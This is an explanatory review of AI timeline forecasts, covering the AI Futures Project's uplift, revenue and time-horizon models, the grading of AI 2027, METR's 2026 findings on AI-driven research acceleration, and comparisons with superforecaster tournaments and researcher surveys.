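The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had. Its authors attributed most of the shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and said that modelling changes had affected their views more than new evidence. Titotal's critique had led them to a bug in how the old model handled this speedup, but fixing the bug had moved the old median by only nine months, so most of the shift came from the redesign.

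The authors' own forecasts changed less than the model's. Lifland's date for the superhuman coder had already been 2030, about a year later than the old model's. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a separate post to correct misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

Most of the April revision came from new data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a new version of METR's time horizon measurements and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

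Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one. This was a judgment based on how much Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and no measurement required it. The change removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take six months at his new rate if growth is exponential. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, so perhaps a third of the shift came from this judgment.

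The authors found some problems themselves. Until August, their model let a company benefit from better methods without spending time training a new AI model to use them. Adding the training time lowered the probability of very fast progress after coding is automated. They also removed an approximation that would have made the forecast date too early because it ignored AI's existing contribution to research.

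In August they clarified that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without, for instance, a government slowdown. Some of them had already been forecasting on that basis, although their documentation implied the opposite. Part of the difference between an early forecast and a later one could therefore come from a change in the question.

### Why the team looked beyond time horizons

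In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) named two "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons to forecast the automated coder. The first is that nobody knows which time horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. The second is that people disagree strongly about how superexponential growth will be, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously. Reviewers of AI 2027 had raised both problems the year before.

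Time horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. The writer had expected it to be only four times longer. The paper also estimates that the horizon on tasks picked at random inside AI companies is a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks.

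Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap. At 80% success, the time horizons he inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. If estimates of the gap differ by a factor of ten or more, a forecaster can't use benchmark results alone to predict when AI will be able to do a company's real work.

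The team now had two alternatives to METR's trend. One was coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and the other was the leading company's revenue. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had said in the spring that a solid trend in uplift would be significantly better than METR's trend. The August model runs separately with each of the three measures and combines the results using weights that each author chose. All three authors gave uplift the most weight.

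### The three-parameter uplift model

The team published a simple version of the uplift method that readers can calculate by hand. If u is the uplift today, U is the uplift at which an automated coder exists, and D is the time in which (uplift − 1) doubles, then:

months to automated coder = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

The formula subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. An engineer with an uplift of 1.5 gets 50% more done, and one doubling raises that to 100%, an uplift of 2.

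Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The other rows change one of his numbers at a time.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Threshold | Months needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
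| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

In February 2026, METR reported an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 from a study of developers. METR thought its results were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The results were also at least six months old by August. If uplift was 1.2 in February and grew at Kokotajlo's rate, it would have been almost 1.5 by August, leaving about 27 months instead of 33.

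The doubling time has the largest effect, because any percentage error in it causes the same percentage error in the wait. An error in today's uplift matters less, since halving the gain from AI adds one doubling time, or five months, to the wait. The threshold matters less than it did with time horizons. Using the full model's median of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months, whereas the two thresholds in AI 2027 were more than two years apart at a constant doubling time.

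In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more coding tasks, and growth in computation and research staff can change too. The model also calculates the capability threshold at which AI could do all the coding alone, using the forecaster's figures for today's uplift and how fast it is growing.

One reader of the August update disputed any use of uplift to forecast the automated coder. The reader argued that however much faster AI makes programmers, a company can't fire them until AI works without them. For example, if AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the other 5% at their usual speed, uplift would be 20, but the company would still need its programmers.

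A reply in the AI Futures Project discussion defended the method, arguing that AI was already taking over coding gradually and would continue until it could do everything. The reader accepted that the two might be related, but thought the error could go in either direction. The best programmers might pass an uplift of 32 before any manager would rely on AI alone, or managers might start giving work directly to AI well before then. The full model assumes that AI will eventually handle every coding task, but today's uplift doesn't show how difficult the last few will be.

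### How much the forecast depends on employee surveys

The estimate of the doubling time comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic's staff. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 4 for Mythos Preview about seven months later. The gain (uplift minus 1) grew from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings, which implies a doubling time of two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-run capability trend, and adjusting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

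The two surveys differed, according to a footnote in the AI Futures Project post. The earlier figure is a median among people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The later figure is a geometric mean, which a few very high answers can raise more easily than a median, so the growth could look too fast. But heavy users probably gain more from AI than other staff do, which would make the earlier figure too high and the growth look too slow. The two numbers alone don't show which effect is larger.

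METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey of this kind in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, concluding that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's usefulness.

The August update accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that a constant bias wouldn't affect the doubling time. This is true if employees exaggerate the gain by the same factor in both surveys. If they report three times the real gain each time, the real gain still grew twelvefold. The argument fails if they exaggerated more as the models improved.

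Kokotajlo's estimates are less sensitive to this than the surveys. If staff were right about 1.25 in September 2025 and his own figure of 2 was right for August 2026, the gain rose from 0.25 to 1 in 11 months. It therefore doubled once every five and a half months, which is close to the rate he used. He had lengthened the survey-based estimate partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought progress was slower.

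### Revenue, and why three methods agreed

The revenue method relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship until revenue reaches a level they associate with an automated coder. They expect growth to slow soon, so they use current growth of fivefold to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold.

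*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) shows why even the current rate of revenue growth is hard to interpret. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, making up a larger share of the total, while OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold. A forecaster who follows only the leading company has to decide whether its past growth rate can continue once it supplies most of the market.

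Readers considered revenue the weakest of the three measures. One pointed out that sales can rise because of wider adoption or generous financing while AI's abilities stay the same. Another expected competition to hold down prices even if abilities rose quickly. The authors accept that revenue depends on more than capability. In the spring discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, they had no confident forecast of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue even for the end of the year.

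With Kokotajlo's inputs, the versions of the model based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. This struck him because he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results, and it made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements, because the same person chose all the inputs and all three versions use the same projections of computation and research. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs.

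### Adjusting the output by judgment

Each author then adjusted the model's output to produce an all-things-considered forecast for August. Kokotajlo adjusted it least, making his distribution slightly narrower and moving his date one month earlier to reflect how closely events were following AI 2027.

Lifland moved his forecast later for the same reasons as in December, mainly possible undiscovered mistakes, but also a possible shortage of training data, especially where AI-generated data is a poor substitute. He thought his adjusted date for AI 2027 had turned out better than the model's output, but he allowed less for mistakes this time because the new model had been tested more.

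In his first forecast published with the team, Brendan Halstead lowered his model's probabilities for an automated coder because he thought they were overconfident. The chance of one by January 2030 went from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He had a reason to go higher, because early test results suggested that Claude Opus 5 was as good as human experts at choosing research directions on some checkable tasks. He also had a reason to go lower, because AI might become more capable without becoming reliable enough for a company to trust it.

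| August forecast for automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree much more about the chance of a long delay than about the chance of an early arrival. The gap between their medians has stayed at about two years since December, even though both medians moved earlier. One reader found it odd that colleagues who shared so much evidence hadn't persuaded each other, and said this made the work less convincing. Another preferred to see the disagreement. A single team forecast would have been easier to quote, but it would have hidden that the same model supports both dates.

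One reader also found an inconsistency in Kokotajlo's forecasts. His median for a superhuman AI researcher was December 2028, a month after his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, although the researcher should come first. This kind of error can occur when a forecaster adjusts one milestone by judgment and leaves another alone, even if the underlying model is consistent.

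### Grading AI 2027

The team also compares events with the AI 2027 scenario and uses the result to forecast. For each measurable prediction, it calculates how fast progress has been relative to the scenario. A score of 100% means progress matches the scenario's pace, and 50% means it is half as fast.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. The figure depended on how they combined the scores. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. By August, after dropping some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power, they put it at 70% to 90%.

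The largest miss was public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all on the survey the authors had chosen. They suspected the survey was a poor measure. A commenter said public attention shouldn't influence a timeline forecast anyway, because it has little effect on how fast AI improves. One of the authors agreed that they perhaps should have left it out.

A critic of the February grading noted that uplift was also far behind, at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the overall figure of 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Part of the shortfall arose because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Revenue, by contrast, was at 80% of the prediction in February and later exceeded it.

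The scenario described mid-2026 less accurately than the start of the year. China hadn't merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies hadn't secured themselves against the attackers the scenario named. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close, since the gap was about seven months on the ECI.

The authors convert the grade into a date by lengthening the scenario's remaining timeline. At 75% of the predicted pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. Both dates follow if the scenario reaches that milestone about 20 months after its publication in April 2025, since 20/0.75 is about 27 months and 20/0.6 is about 33.

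This method doesn't require a threshold for time horizons or uplift, but it assumes that the scenario is wrong only about the speed of progress, not the course it takes. In AI 2027, progress accelerates because AI does more of the research. An average that includes data centres and benchmark scores could appear on track even if that acceleration never happened, or fail to reflect it when it began.

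### The November 2026 update

Less than three months after the August forecasts, METR published an investigation of AI research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

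Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2 to the power 0.8. By that estimate, reality was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although earlier gradings had found uplift far behind it. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

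The update focuses on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. All the authors now thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Since automated coding comes before fully automated research, Lifland's median for the automated coder must have moved from January 2030 to 2027 or earlier.

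They reached these dates with several methods:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of the August model in which the speed-up reaches 1.7 by November 2026 gives February 2027.

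The last method deserves the least trust because it takes a model that METR's findings had just contradicted and relies on the few runs that happened to agree with them. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later. They investigated why their model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion, and they asked readers to report mistakes because they had published quickly.

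The episode also suggests that Lifland's habit of adding time for unknown mistakes may not always help. It helped with AI 2027, whose errors had mostly made its dates too early, but if METR is right, the August model's largest error made its dates too late.

### Responses to the November forecast

Researchers who wrote the older reports also took METR's findings seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires that progress be twice as fast as before and that AI be a plausible cause. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

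In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought many people were reacting late to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months, and worried that some were now going too far.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that computation for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers, and METR had ruled out only faster growth in training computation as a major cause. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli estimated that doubling experimental computation relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

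Tadepalli also doubted Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI sped up their work, which had reached 12-fold in informal polls by October. He calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computation, to keep using the best models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converted this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times for the researchers and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

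That estimate is probably too low because it relies on a comparison with GPT-5.2, which was already useful. Tadepalli himself expected the true figure to be somewhat higher. Multiplying his two effects gives overall progress about 1.4 times as fast as before, which is within METR's range but well below its central estimate. His criticism is therefore compatible with METR's measurement of faster progress, but it challenges using that measurement to make a forecast, because acceleration from extra computers won't compound in the way that acceleration from better AI researchers might.

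Davidson, whose compute-centric model had put AGI in 2040, updated strongly towards earlier automation of AI research. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, he updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress after people are no longer needed. He reasoned that more AI labour had already made research about twice as fast without computation running short, which ruled out the strictest views about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still appear later.

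This argument depends on the point that Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic also expanded its experimental computation faster than usual, the speed-up doesn't show how much extra labour can achieve without more computers. Six days later, Davidson published a revised version that made explicit that his strong update took METR's report at face value.

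## Comparing reports with other forecasts and with events

Agreement among timeline reports is weak evidence that they are right, because their writers read one another's work and share many assumptions. Reviewers can also compare a report with forecasts by people who had no part in it and with events since its publication.

### The 2022 tournament's inputs to Cotra's model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June through October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They worked in teams, argued in writing and could change their answers throughout.

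Three of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model: the price of computation, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of training image-recognition networks. Hadshar took the median answers of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who responded to each question and converted them into inputs for the model.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
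| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the computation required to halve | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The questions didn't match Cotra's inputs exactly. The organisers asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra assumed that big companies pay between a third and a half of that. This accounts for a good part of the difference in the first row. In the last row, the superforecasters predicted progress on one narrow task up to 2030, while Cotra predicted progress towards a transformative model up to 2100.

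Even so, Cotra's numbers imply much larger training runs than the superforecasters'. Multiplying her cost by her FLOP per dollar gives a largest run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025, some 150 times the superforecasters' figure for 2024. The superforecasters also expected spending to grow and hardware to improve more slowly, so the gap in physical computation widens to nearly five orders of magnitude by 2045. They expected faster algorithmic progress, but even if it lasted all twenty years, it would close at most about two of those orders of magnitude.

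Hadshar then ran Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs, keeping Cotra's own estimate of the computation required.

| Inputs used | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
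| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Spending growth made the biggest difference. The experts' inputs were generally closer to Cotra's but produced similar dates, except that their most aggressive answers gave a 51% chance by 2050. Too few AI specialists answered these questions for Hadshar to analyse them separately, so the "experts" here include people who work on nuclear weapons, biosecurity and climate.

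The superforecasters' inputs give a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, more than nine times the 3.75% they gave when the organisers asked them directly. They did not forecast 2090 themselves, and they probably doubted the model as well as Cotra's numbers. But their direct answers are inconsistent. They gave a 3% chance that world output would grow more than 15% in at least one year by 2100 and a 3.75% chance of the same thing by 2070, when the chance by the later date can't be lower. The experts were even less consistent, with 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070.

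### Which group proved closer

By 2023, some of the inputs could be measured. Epoch AI estimated that the best chips delivered 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, slightly more than Cotra expected for 2025 and six times what the superforecasters expected for 2024. It also estimated that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train in 2022. The superforecasters made their forecast that same year, before OpenAI announced the model, and their figure for the end of 2024 was lower.

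In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar judged that Cotra was more likely to be right about hardware and spending, and the superforecasters about algorithmic progress. Later measurements support this. The superforecasters' halving time of 1.6 years was closer than Cotra's to the figure Epoch AI measured, though still about twice as long. Hadshar's own preferred inputs gave a 53% chance by 2050, slightly higher than Cotra's. Hadshar disclosed having worked with the Forecasting Research Institute since November 2022.

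Kokotajlo, who had reviewed Hadshar's comparison, found the spending forecasts baffling. The median superforecaster expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost $100 million, and even the 95th percentile was only $250 million. Another commenter called the forecasts low but not ridiculous, because they predated ChatGPT and Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI. Kokotajlo replied that Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing. Discussion between the experts and superforecasters didn't help much. The experts started with much higher forecasts for 2030 and lowered them after the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by less.

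His larger complaint was that the tournament had left out the most important input, the computation required. He got a median of about 2030 when he used a requirement he considered reasonable and left Cotra's other numbers unchanged. Hadshar accepted that this input mattered more, but pointed out that anyone who shares Cotra's view of it should still care about a shift from 2050 to 2090.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates the training computation required from scaling laws, the measured relationship between a model's performance and its training computation. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of 2036 under the model's default settings. Those settings also include newer data on spending and hardware, so the estimated requirement explains only part of the difference from Cotra's forecast.

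The tournament's first questions have now resolved, including several about AI. The table compares the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
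| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four tests all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so multiplying the ratios as if the tests were independent, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, is misleading. It is safer to treat the four results as one large surprise, and the experts were less surprised by it.

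Across all 38 resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they tended to expect faster technological progress in general.

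Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is mildly encouraging for timeline models built on trends, although the rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly.

### The superforecasters who read Carlsmith's report

With funding from Open Philanthropy, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and estimate the probability of each premise in its argument. According to Carlsmith's account, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the company also asked them three questions about when AGI would arrive and one about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI that people can't control.

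Hadshar inferred what superforecasters might think of Cotra's model from answers to other questions. Good Judgment's panelists had read the argument they were judging and could explain which parts they rejected. Carlsmith linked to the panelists' individual estimates and reviews, so readers can check whether those who thought catastrophe unlikely did so because they expected AGI to come late or because they expected people to control it. Only the first reason is an objection to short timelines.

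The panelists' accuracy in forecasting geopolitics doesn't establish that they are good at forecasting AGI. The panel is valuable mostly because of the reasons the panelists gave, and because Open Philanthropy didn't have to choose people who were already interested in AI risk.

### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

Surveys of AI researchers include far more people. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the future of their field. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance of full automation of labour, meaning that machines could take over every occupation, was 2116.

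Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every job. The date for occupations therefore shouldn't be 69 years after the date for tasks. Some researchers may have thought about laws or public resistance when they read about occupations, though the question was about what machines could do. People may also picture something narrower when they read "task" than when they imagine replacing a surgeon or a teacher.

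The answers also depended on whether the question named a year and asked for a probability, or named a probability and asked for a year. This suggests that most respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out when they saw the question. A timeline report, by contrast, reflects months of thought but only one person's judgment.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that the previous year's survey had put the median for the first milestone at 2060. Moving 13 years earlier in one year is a big change, but the medians for the two definitions differ by five times as much.

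Analysts also have to use judgment to turn the answers into a single date. They fit a curve to each researcher's three pairs of years and probabilities, then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that there are several defensible ways to do both. Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 5%, 10% and 90% for the same year. Their average is 35% and their median is 10%, so the method of combining them could change the forecast date by decades.

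The people who answer may also be unusually optimistic about AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the study, by comparing response rates, and found that they were similar for most groups. That makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but people who answered may still have different opinions from people of the same age, country and seniority who didn't.

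### Panels and prediction sites up to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same people repeatedly, which makes changes of opinion easier to interpret. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them about an AI system that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

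In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expected the system in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. People can easily quote these dates without the condition. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is only 40%, which is half of 80%. Their conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so their overall chance passes 50% in about 2057.

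| Group and date of forecast | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2060 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Advanced AI | 2060 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Advanced AI | 2046 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus and Manifold combined, late 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
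| Panel experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |

(The tournament's dates for advanced AI come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*)

Anyone can forecast on the websites Metaculus and Manifold, so they attract people who follow AI closely. Their users predicted that AGI would arrive almost two decades earlier than the panel did. Different definitions of AGI may explain some of the gap, but the panel's experts were also slow to raise their expectations. Over nine months of fast progress, their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose by only 0.2 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology as important as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39.

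Some of the panel's questions ask what share of panellists will later choose a particular description of events, because this gives a definite answer to score. This wording has already led to one misunderstanding. The institute first reported one result as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say events most resembled that scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* welcomed the institute's correction and thanked titotal, the critic of AI 2027, for helping to bring it about.

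### Alexander's verdict on Cotra's critics

In his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reviewed the arguments about biological anchors and concluded that Cotra had won most of them but got the date wrong. Progress since 2020 has come mainly from more computation, as she expected. Researchers have also been able to express improvements in methods as a multiple of computation, which he had found hard to believe when he first read the report.

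Yudkowsky had predicted that a new kind of method would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such change so far. The closest was a faster rise in time horizons from about 2024, when developers began letting models do more computation before answering, but he thinks this was too small to count. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before 2050, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found it slow and invented something better. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding quickly, which would make Yudkowsky right about the date without the new method he had emphasised.

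Yudkowsky deserves some credit for this, but less than he would for a forecast with a date. His argument would have failed only if deep learning had progressed slowly and nobody had found a replacement for it in thirty years.

Alexander also gives nostalgebraist partial credit for seeing that an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses, though nostalgebraist chose the wrong guess as the main example. He gives Hobbhahn the most credit, for expecting faster algorithmic progress and for warning that fixed inputs made the model overconfident. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Alexander thinks giving the growth rates a range might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress and made early dates look more likely.

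He has little patience with the critics who said that forecasters wanted to create hype or frighten people, or that probabilities about AI were meaningless. Some accused forecasters of choosing dates too distant to check, and others of choosing dates early enough that they would benefit personally. He also rejects the idea that an unreliable forecast is a reason to relax, since AI could just as well come sooner than forecast.

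These verdicts are provisional because AGI hasn't arrived. Alexander is comparing Cotra's date with today's forecasts, which he puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If progress stalled and AGI came in 2055, Cotra's date would look good and Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date would look bad. Alexander doesn't discuss Lin, whose doubt that current designs can reach AGI is unresolved for the same reason. He also wrote that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development, but METR's November report has made that judgment out of date.

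### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Forecasts about the next year or two allow a firmer comparison. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When these leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

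| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
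| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most of the panel. On the programming benchmark, the median expert expected AI to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. AI passed 33% before 2026 began.

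Mathematics produced the largest error. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, and reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the panel put the chance by 2040 at about 81%, while another quarter put it at only 30%.

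Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also assumed that benchmark scores would rise in a straight line. But the same amount of progress that doubled a score from 2% to 4% may later raise it from 10% to 20%, rather than to 12%.

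Scoring year-end forecasts in October favours the conclusion that they were too low, because AI can beat a forecast early but can't be said to have fallen short until the year is over. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 looks too high but can't yet count as a miss. The timing affects close results, such as the revenue forecast in the table, but it can't explain a score of 94% where Todd had predicted 32%.

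A different group of forecasters did much better over a shorter period. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also nearly right about RE-Bench. They underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. Their forecast of 60% for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, looked close until Epoch AI corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. Forecasters who expected AGI soon did about as well as those who expected it late.

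So forecasters could predict benchmarks a year ahead if they knew the latest results. FrontierMath scores had already jumped from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model. But when the forecasters were wrong, they mostly guessed too low. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

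Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue forecast was too low: it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

However, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026.

### Whether 2050 could still be right

That last result matters for Cotra's report because her forecast was about economic growth. Critics often treat 2050 as her date for AGI and conclude that her forecast was off by about twenty years. One forum commenter objects that her definition requires AI capable of raising world economic growth tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. Most economists doubt that growth will reach even 6% this century. The commenter thinks a median of about 2050 is still reasonable for something so extreme, but prefers 2045.

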